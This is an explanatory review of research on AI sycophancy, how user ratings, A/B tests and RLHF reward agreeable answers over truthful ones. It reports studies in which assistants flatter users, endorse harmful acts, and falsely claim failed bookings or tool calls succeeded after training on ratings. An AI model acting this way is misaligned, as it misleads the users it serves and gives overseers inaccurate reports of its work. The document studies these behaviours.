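# Why deployed AI services are rewarded for pleasing users rather than telling them the truth

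## What an agreeable answer is and why a service might prefer it

A language model is the trained program that writes the replies of a chatbot or AI assistant. Companies sell access to these programs or build them into products such as general assistants like ChatGPT, shopping helpers, and the chat windows on airline websites. A company judges its service mostly by what users do, such as whether they tap thumbs-up or thumbs-down, return the next day, close the chat, or ask for a human. These actions show how users reacted to an answer, but not whether it was true.

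An agreeable answer gives the user what they hoped to hear, while a truthful answer states what the system has good evidence for, including bad news, failure and uncertainty. The difference is usually harmless, because people like correct answers and can use them, and one answer is often both agreeable and truthful. It matters when the truth is unwelcome and the user cannot check it on the spot, such as when a business plan is weak, a parcel will be late or a booking did not go through. When an answer cannot be both, the fault that researchers have studied most is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the facts or sound judgment do not support it.

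### Agreement, courtesy and plain error

An AI service should agree with a user who is right, such as one who says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a reply validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction. The paper's automated grader first labels the user's claim (valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on) and then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags the reply only if the reply fails to correct a claim that needed correcting.

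*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply must meet three conditions to count as sycophantic. First, the user gives a cue, such as a belief, an assumption or a flattering view of themselves. Second, the reply shifts toward that cue. Third, the shift makes the reply less honest or rigorous, by dropping a caveat, leaving a false premise unexamined or expressing more certainty than the evidence allows. Politeness, empathy and genuine agreement do not meet the third condition. A reply can meet it without containing a false sentence, for example by listing only the strengths of a weak business plan. The researchers have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is a workable proposal but not yet an established standard.

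Politeness is easily mistaken for sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I like this poem. Do you like it?" about a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be poor. A reply that grants the poem some appeal but still calls it flawed is courteous and independent, while the bare reply "I like the poem" is sycophantic without being courteous. Common measures of sycophancy can confuse it with courtesy. The researchers took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and had a language model rewrite them to acknowledge the poster's point of view. The rewritten comments kept the verdict that the poster was in the wrong in 97.9% of cases, yet four widely used indicators scored them as much more sycophantic than the originals. Some of what looks like a preference for flattery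 may therefore be a preference for civility.

A developer who trained a model to score well on such indicators might produce the opposite fault, a model that sticks to the facts but brushes the person aside. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, call this the paternalism trap. They imagine a user who believes the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated him for it. A good reply says that the earth is round and also takes the humiliation seriously. They therefore score giving in on the facts separately from acknowledging what the user went through.

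Warmth of tone is also a separate property, at least by definition. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, defined warmth through rewriting instructions that called for empathy, reassurance and an informal style while keeping every factual detail unchanged. Models trained to be warm nevertheless became less reliable and more sycophantic, so a company that wants only a friendlier tone may also get a less accurate model. Users don't dislike every facet of perceived sycophancy, either. Rehani, de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, found that people associate one facet, excitement, with good qualities in a chatbot, but don't do the same for obsequiousness.

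*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, the usual name for output with no grounding in reality or in the available data. A sycophantic reply leans toward the user and may or may not be accurate, whereas a hallucination is a breakdown of information even if it pleases the user.

A false answer given to please the user can look identical to one caused by a technical fault. Many services now use agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested how agents respond when a tool fails. Between 10% and 25% of the time, they stated a result the tool had never returned or made up an excuse for not giving one, and the rate varied with the prompt. The most important factor was whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Agents that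 received a clear signal reported the failure honestly, and one extra sentence in the prompt cut the dishonest replies by a factor of about ten. A false "your booking is confirmed" may therefore come from a missing error message rather than from pressure to please. Evidence of such pressure would have to show that the false claim becomes more common when ratings reward it.

### Deference to a claim and deference to a person

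Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours in them by two distinctions. The first is whether a reply defers to the user's position (their claims and opinions) or to the user as a person (their abilities, character and feelings). The second is whether it does so openly or by implication. The figures in brackets give the number of papers that dealt with each kind; some papers dealt with several.

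| The reply defers to | Openly | By implication |
|---|---|---|
| Position: facts and logic | Gives up a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on from a false premise without correcting it (11) |
| Position: opinions and values | Adopts the user's stance (30) | Selects evidence or hedges in favour of the user's leaning (16) |
| Person: traits | Praises the user's ability or work (12) | Lowers the standard it applies to the user (1) |
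| Person: emotions | Endorses a feeling, warranted or not (11) | Leaves out feedback that might cause discomfort (5) |

Researchers have mostly studied cases that are easy to score, such as whether a service corrects a user who says that seven times eight is 54. Omission and soft reassurance are much harder to score, and they are also what one would expect from a provider that wants to keep its customers comfortable.

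Tests that measure different behaviours can rank the same model in opposite ways. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, which tests personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it is. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave open deference to the person an average of 1.15 and implied deference only 0.14, close to neutral. Deference to a position scored above 1 whether open or implied. About three quarters of the experts also believed that users prefer sycophantic replies, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for validating answers in three collections of human ratings.

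Company policies have the same gaps. OpenAI's published rules for its models state that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". Ye and colleagues argue that OpenAI treats sycophancy chiefly as a failure of accuracy, that Anthropic treats it chiefly as a failure of character, and that neither clearly addresses the implied forms. A company can therefore truthfully report less sycophancy after reducing only the kind described in one row of the table.

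A false report of success doesn't fit the table well. A customer who asks for a flight just wants the flight. She has asserted nothing and isn't seeking praise. The same is true of a customer who is given an arrival time that is too early. Such answers are agreeable without being flattering, though the incentive behind them can be the same as for flattery.

### Two meanings of routing

A model router is software that selects which of several AI models answers a message. A company might run a large, expensive model alongside a small, cheap one and send easy questions to the small one. The router doesn't write the answers, but if the company tunes it on user ratings, it may learn to pick whichever model pleases users most.

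Navigation, ride and delivery apps do routing in the older sense of advising on a journey, and they show an estimated time of arrival. The estimate is a definite claim that users can check against the clock, usually within the hour. By contrast, few people could say which model wrote the reply they just read, let alone whether another would have served them better. If it matters how soon users can catch an error, a pleasing falsehood should be harder to sustain about arrival times than about the choice of model.

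### From a user's reaction to revenue

When a person reads an answer and reacts to it, the company records the reaction. The record includes user feedback, which is the ratings people give deliberately, and behaviour, such as a return visit or a cancelled subscription. Engineers may then use the ratings in training as a reward signal, a score that makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Managers consult the same figures when they decide whether to release a new version. People who return renew subscriptions and see advertisements, and this revenue gives the company a reason to provide more of whatever brought them back.

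Companies can want user ratings without intending to deceive anyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons: the ratings are free, satisfied users use the product more, and ratings help a model adapt to individual people. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI used thumbs ratings in training its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and released the update based on positive signals from early users.

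The standard way to decide whether to release a new version of a product is an A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour. Suppose one group keeps the current chatbot and another gets a version with a different conversational style. After two weeks, analysts compare retention, the share of users who came back within a set time such as a day or a week. They may also compare daily active users, the number of different people who use the product on a given day. Customer-service departments rely more on the customer satisfaction score, the average rating customers give a contact, usually as soon as it ends.

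Random assignment makes such a trial good evidence that the new version caused the change, but the trial shows effects only on what was measured. If the new version raised retention by assuring people that their plans were sound, the results would look the same as if it had given better advice.

How much of this a payer notices depends on who is paying. Subscribers see every answer and can cancel over a bad one, but they often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may never find out it was wrong. Advertisers buy attention and see views, clicks and perhaps sales, but mostly not the answers around their advertisements. A business that uses a customer service bot typically sees a summary of how many chats ended without a human and what the satisfaction score was. But the business also owns the booking system and pays the refunds, so it could check every task the bot reports as done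 against its own records, if someone made the effort.

Simulations suggest that agents make fewer false claims when customers can check the outcome. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom service tasks. When only the agent could act on the system, agents claimed success in 44% to 52% of failures. When a simulated customer could verify the outcome independently, they did so in 3%. Only one type of task allowed that verification, so other features of that task may explain part of the difference.

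### A failed booking, rated at once and rated later

The timing of a rating can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a customer asks a bot to book a flight, and the booking fails. If the bot says "done", the customer rates it 5 out of 5 immediately, but 1 on the travel date, when there is no seat. If the bot admits the failure, the customer rates it 2 immediately, but 4 later, because there was time to book elsewhere.

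Suppose the company collects the same share, d, of each bot's ratings later. The false answer then averages 5(1 − d) + 1d = 5 − 4d, and the honest answer averages 2(1 − d) + 4d = 2 + 2d. The false answer has the higher average whenever d is below one half.

| Share of ratings collected later (d) | Bot that says "done" | Bot that admits the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
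| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A company that asks for a score only when the chat closes has set d to zero. To raise d, it must write to customers after their travel date and match each reply to the original conversation. Users often discover errors late. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user complaints and found that 10.3% involved false reports of completed work. One of those users learned only afterwards that one of 15 files had never been updated.

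The threshold of one half comes from the chosen numbers. In general, if the false answer scores L points higher at first and M points lower later, it wins while d is below L/(L + M). A rating scale also limits M, since a traveller who lost a holiday cannot give less than 1, the same score as one who lost an hour. The result also depends on who replies. Furious customers may be more likely to answer a late survey, but those who have left for good may not answer at all.

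Real failures are also mixed in with many successes, so they have little effect on the average rating. If one booking in twenty fails and every successful booking earns a 5, the false bot averages 5.00 in immediate ratings and the honest one averages 4.85. An analyst would see a small, steady disadvantage for the honest version and nothing to explain it.

Measured ratings are less lopsided than the invented ones. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots and rate it immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65, while that of the chatbot trained on feedback that accounted for simulated outcomes went from 3.69 to 3.71. In the same calculation as before, these averages put the less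 truthful chatbot ahead only while fewer than about 5% of ratings come late. Its immediate lead of 0.05 is small enough to be due to chance. Shoppers could not tell the two chatbots apart until they learned the outcome, so they did not penalize honesty in their immediate ratings.

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to say "done" in almost exactly this case. Their booking tool returned an error that the customer could not see. A language model simulated the customers, who tended to rate the assistant lower when it mentioned the error. The assistant was a small model by current standards and had already been through safety training. After further training on those ratings, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the customer out of the trip, asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

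## What users reward when they rate an AI's answers

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a language model played the customers who gave lower ratings to the honest booking assistant, and real people may judge differently. Several research groups have had people talk to and rate chatbots that differ in how readily they agree. People mostly gave lower ratings to chatbots that disagreed with them or withheld approval. But in the two experiments that made a model more flattering than its default, the extra flattery did not improve ratings.

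### Approval in personal quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI models approve of what users do. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum on quarrels that had blamed the poster in each case, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the forum cases and endorsed the potentially harmful act in 47% of the statements.

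The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, reported this as a ratio, saying that a model is 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. The paper's charts suggest that the figure is a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, the human rate was 39% and the models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%. A 49% relative increase would put them at about 58%. On the forum posts, the human rate is zero, so a ratio can't be calculated. The three gaps, 48, 51 and 47 points, also average about 49. This reading is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues don't spell out the calculation in the main text. If it is right, the models approved more than twice as often as people did on the advice requests.

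These rates cover only replies that took a clear side, which the median model did on 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that human annotators could reliably tell approval from disapproval, but not implied approval from neutrality. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, 1,605 people imagined being the poster in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or, like the forum, disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

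Approval made people more certain that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chat and by 43% and 62% in the two reading experiments. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live chat and by 21% and 28% in the reading experiments. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

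People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the approving chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to bring it similar questions. The quality gap in the live chat was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. This is far larger than the less truthful chatbot's immediate lead in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, probably because people notice at once when a chatbot takes the other side in a quarrel.

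A friendlier tone didn't change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Labeling the reply as human or AI didn't change those judgments either, although people gave higher ratings when it was labeled human.

The ratings are weaker evidence that users dislike honesty than they first appear, because the experiments compared approval with condemnation. In the reading experiments, the disapproving reply matched the forum's verdict. In the live chat, nobody had judged the quarrel, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous situations. A chatbot that condemns people whatever they tell it is no more truthful than one that always approves, so some of its low ratings may have been deserved. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and add that people often read neutral replies as approval.

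### Accuracy under pressure

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a chatbot's ordinary behaviour with more and less agreeable versions. They made four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before a conversation. The objective persona was told to put accuracy first, to stay respectful, and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The default persona had no such instructions. The soft-sycophantic persona was told to look for reasons why the user might be right and to raise concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona was told to agree even if that meant being less accurate.

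The researchers tested each persona's accuracy in two ways. They asked it general-knowledge questions with no user opinion attached, and they asked it questions from TruthfulQA, which tempt people into common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one persona and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each persona than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

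| Persona | Correct, plain questions | Correct, under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 54% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four personas did about equally well on plain questions, so the prompts changed how firmly the model held to an answer without much affecting how many it could get right. People gave the persona that held firmest the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it about half a point less than the default persona. The default persona's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic persona.

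This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the 200 participants discussed questions with no agreed answer (content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) and never saw how the personas performed on the accuracy tests. They may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the persona expressed it, and Naveed and Fain point out that their prompts changed both together. The largest gap was in respect, which suggests that manner played a part. Isley and colleagues' rewritten forum comments show that a model can soften a criticism without withdrawing it.

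People's confidence also fell more often with the objective persona, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the default persona, although the difference across all four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. People changed their opinion ratings in roughly 37% of discussions, about equally often with each persona.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, and those with the soft-sycophantic persona added about 7. A language model graded the final emails about equally good in all four groups. The firmer feedback had led people to do more work without measurably improving their emails, so they had no visible benefit to reward. The emails may have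 been too easy for better advice to matter.

### Advice on choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied how agreeable advice affects people's choices. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each person ten of 30 tasks that economists often study, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, or deciding how much money to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending little or a lot. One group then made its choices straight away, without AI. The others first talked for a few minutes to either a default chatbot or a more sycophantic one, which had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

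The default chatbot was already sycophantic by the researchers' measure. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, and for the more sycophantic version the share was 77%. To find out whether the chats pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, Conlon and Schwardmann fitted this equation:

Choice = α + β₀·Up + β₁·Chat·Up + β₂·Chat·Down + error

Up is 1 for people leaning up, Down is 1 for people leaning down, and Chat is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. Each is 0 otherwise. β₀ is the gap between the two camps without AI, β₁ is the shift the chat caused among people leaning up, and β₂ is the shift it caused among people leaning down. If the chatbot widened the gap, β₁ − β₂ would be positive.

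With the default chatbot, β₁ was −0.113 and β₂ was 0.103, so the camps moved about 0.22 standard deviations closer together. One standard deviation here is the typical spread of choices among people who didn't chat. The gap without AI was 1.03 standard deviations, so the chat closed about a fifth of it. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the chatbot, though agreeable, still mentioned enough overlooked facts and counterarguments to have this effect. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without any chat, so the added flattery cancelled most of the effect.

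Few specialists expected this. Of 249 researchers whom the authors surveyed, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the camps apart.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and the researchers acted on one of these answers for a randomly chosen 1% of participants. About 65% said yes overall. The figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, but this difference is only weakly significant. A better model had a larger effect, as participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the newer GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

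The researchers also checked whether AI models on the market are becoming more flattering. They sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as its more sycophantic one. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, though this could be due to chance. At that pace, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic chatbot. The survey covers only first replies about economic decisions, so it would not detect a model that becomes more flattering over a long personal conversation.

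### How far the results conflict

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI distorts judgment, while Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that AI advice tends to improve it. Much of this disagreement comes from the comparison each team chose. Conlon and Schwardmann object that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one, which can't show how talking to an AI differs from not talking to one. In the live chat, the two groups ended about one point apart on how right they felt. The approving chatbot may have raised people's confidence, the disapproving one may have lowered it, or both. A third group that thought about their quarrels without talking to a chatbot would have shown how much each chatbot contributed to the gap.

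The objection does not undermine one of Cheng and colleagues' findings, that more approval leaves people more attached to their own side than less approval does. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same when they compared their two chatbots, since the more sycophantic one left people closer to their first leaning. They also allow that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or self-respect is at stake. Both matter a good deal in a quarrel with a friend but little in estimating a tax bill.

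The three teams' findings on ratings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Cheng and colleagues checked that their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products do, so it can represent the default behavior of those products.

| Researchers | Less agreement than the default | More agreement than the default |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Lower quality, trust and intended reuse | Not tested |
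| Naveed and Fain | Lower respect, satisfaction and trust | No significant change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not tested | Slightly lower usefulness, enjoyment and demand |

Ratings seem to rise with agreement up to about the level of current products and then level off. A company that goes by ratings would then have no reason to make its model more flattering, but making it less flattering would lower its ratings. That could explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found flattery in every model they tested but no clear upward trend among models. They suggest that companies may already have matched their models to what users like.

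The levelling off is better established than the drop. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per persona, too few to detect a small advantage for extra flattery, and their default persona already scored 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a higher score. Conlon and Schwardmann had neither problem, with about 10,000 chats and average ratings near 3.5. The evidence for the drop comes from a chatbot that condemned people and a persona whose manner may have put people off. Neither experiment shows what happens to ratings when a chatbot is equally warm but agrees only when it has good reason to.

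Politics may be an exception to the levelling off. In the first of several experiments, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, Rathje and colleagues had 1,083 Americans talk to GPT-4o about gun control. One group used an ordinary chatbot and another used one instructed to validate and affirm. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that participants rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Conlon and Schwardmann add that the standard models in those experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

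### Choosing a chatbot and living with it

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They built three chatbots from GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and style. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the challenging one questioned them, and the neutral one presented several perspectives. A second pass by the model removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

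In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation, talked briefly to three chatbots without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. A company that followed the majority would give everyone the sycophantic version, including the 45% who chose a different one.

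To test whether people tire of flattery over time, the same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no AI, and the others had 12 conversations with one of the three chatbots. The conversations were about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on the advice than people with either of the other chatbots. Their sense of being understood even grew, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot.

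They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with them. This result was exploratory, and the effect is small. Ibrahim and colleagues think it arose because people could now compare their friends with a chatbot that seemed to understand them almost as well.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether users return to a chatbot than about how they rate it. About 16% of the participants with a chatbot dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. But participants earned a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions, and unpaid users might have left the less agreeable chatbots sooner.

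In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on economic choices, the default chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their first leaning than it moved less frequent users. This is a correlation, and frequent users may differ in other ways.

### Whether users notice

Users can generally tell that a chatbot is agreeing with them. In the three-week study, participants' ratings of how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them matched how the researchers had designed it. Users find it much harder to tell whether the agreement is deserved. Cheng and colleagues' participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. In one of the reading experiments, the adviser's approval swayed people more when they thought the adviser was more objective.

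Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people catch a chatbot flattering them. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had become suspicious of stock praise, such as an opening line that called an ordinary question brilliant. Others tested ChatGPT, including one founder who proposed bad business ideas on purpose and found that it supported every one. People also pretended to be someone else, asked a rival model the same question, or noticed that the answer reversed when they rephrased the question.

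All of these methods except spotting stock praise require extra work or prior knowledge. People who post about flattery on such a forum are also likely to be more alert to it than most users, so the study shows how users detect flattery but not how often they do.

Careful reasoning doesn't protect a user who misjudges where the evidence comes from. Batista and Griffiths show this with some probability theory. Suppose a user is trying to discover a hidden rule and has seen one clue, d₀. The user's belief in each possible rule h is then p(h | d₀). The user picks a guess h* according to those beliefs and tells the chatbot, which replies with an example d₁ chosen to fit the guess. A user who takes d₁ for independent evidence updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from data:

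p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)

Averaged over all the guesses and examples that could have come up, the new belief equals the old one, p(h | d₀), so users as a group have learned nothing. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit one guess, which makes them more confident in it whether or not it is right.

In one experiment, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and received further sequences from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot that answers with 8-10-12 then seems to confirm the guess. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule. With one instructed to confirm their guesses, 8.4% did, which is not significantly different, and with random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% did. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about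 as much as explicitly sycophantic ones did.

This default behaviour left people worse informed than random examples did, while Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot made its users more accurate. The results probably differ because an adviser on taxes or savings brings in facts from outside the conversation, whereas the chatbot in the puzzle supplied little except examples. People became more confident in both experiments, so a company that treats confidence or satisfaction as a sign of good advice could not tell the two cases apart.

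Knowing about the problem in general may not help much either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default chatbot had about the same effect on participants whether or not they named sycophancy as a major drawback of AI.

### Saving face and expecting support

Sociologists use the word "face" for the self-image that a person presents to others and wants them to respect. Polite people help each other keep it. ELEPHANT, the test of personal advice on which Gemini did well, draws on this idea. According to Noshin and colleagues, it checks for five ways of protecting a user's face, such as validating feelings, hinting instead of speaking plainly, and accepting the user's account of the situation. On this view, blunt chatbots break an ordinary social rule that sycophantic ones follow too far.

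This explanation fits the low respect ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective persona. It also fits the finding that approval raised ratings in personal quarrels, while extra encouragement on economic tasks slightly lowered them. But those experiments also differed in what they compared, and none varied only the threat to a person's self-image. Almost all the participants were also Americans writing in English, and rules about open criticism vary between cultures.

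Another explanation is that people carry over what they expect from friends. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how much they would value different kinds of support when seeking advice. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, and practical information equally from both. When 391 other people then talked to a chatbot, they felt more understood and reassured by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one. People may therefore reward an AI for something they didn't think they wanted from it. In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, cited by Naveed and Fain, people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted in AI.

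Comfort can be a real benefit. Noshin and colleagues found that people coping with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often deliberately sought affirming replies. When such users rate a conversation highly, they may be honestly reporting that it helped, even if the advice was poor.

The wording of a rating question may therefore determine which qualities users reward. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked about practical advice and new perspectives, participants rated the sycophantic and neutral chatbots about the same. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher when asked about care, recognition and certainty. A thumbs-up button doesn't distinguish users who felt understood from users who learned something useful.

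## How user ratings change a model in training

A rating changes a model's answers only when engineers train the model on it. They usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgments of answers or from a second model that predicts those judgments. The judges are traditionally paid reviewers, but a company can add its users' ratings or rely on them entirely. Training can turn the judges' slight preference for answers that agree with them into a strong tendency to agree.

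### From comparisons to a trained model

The developer first asks reviewers to read a user's message and two possible answers, and to pick the one they judge better. Over many thousands of messages, these choices show how often reviewers prefer one kind of answer to another.

Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single number. They adjust it until its numbers predict the reviewers' choices as well as possible. A widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

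P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance that reviewers prefer A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting estimates the scores from the reviewers' choices. If reviewers pick the agreeable answer in 73% of comparisons, the reward model learns to score it about 1 point higher, whether they picked it because it was accurate or because it was pleasing.

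In the last step, engineers train the answering model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They also penalise it for drifting far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The number β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. With unlimited data and computing power, the best solution is

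new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the rest of the time. The table applies the formula to two cases, one in which the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher and one in which it scores correction 1 point higher.

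| Training pressure (β) | Agrees, if agreement scores higher | Agrees, if correction scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

A lead of 1 point means that reviewers preferred agreement in 73% of comparisons. At the highest pressure in the table, the model agrees more often than that, because training pushes it toward whichever answer scores higher rather than copying the reviewers' mix of preferences. The push grows with β.

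The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time would still agree only about 2% of the time at β = 3. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in what it knows is largely protected, so the danger is greatest where the model was already unsure.

### When reviewers prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that human judgments can favour agreement. According to Shapira and colleagues, reviewers were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis accounted for truthfulness and other qualities. The finding did not establish whether the reward model, the training against it or both made models more sycophantic.

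Shapira and colleagues' answer is that training amplifies a bias already present in the reward, and that the bias comes from one kind of comparison. When reviewers compare two agreeing answers or two corrections, their choices say nothing about agreement itself. Only mixed pairs, with one of each, can do that. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that reviewers prefer the agreeing answer. The bias is then

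B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If B is above zero, the reward model gives agreement the higher average score, and light training makes the model more sycophantic. This assumes reviewers' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If they fit only roughly, B has to exceed a margin that depends on how poor the fit is.

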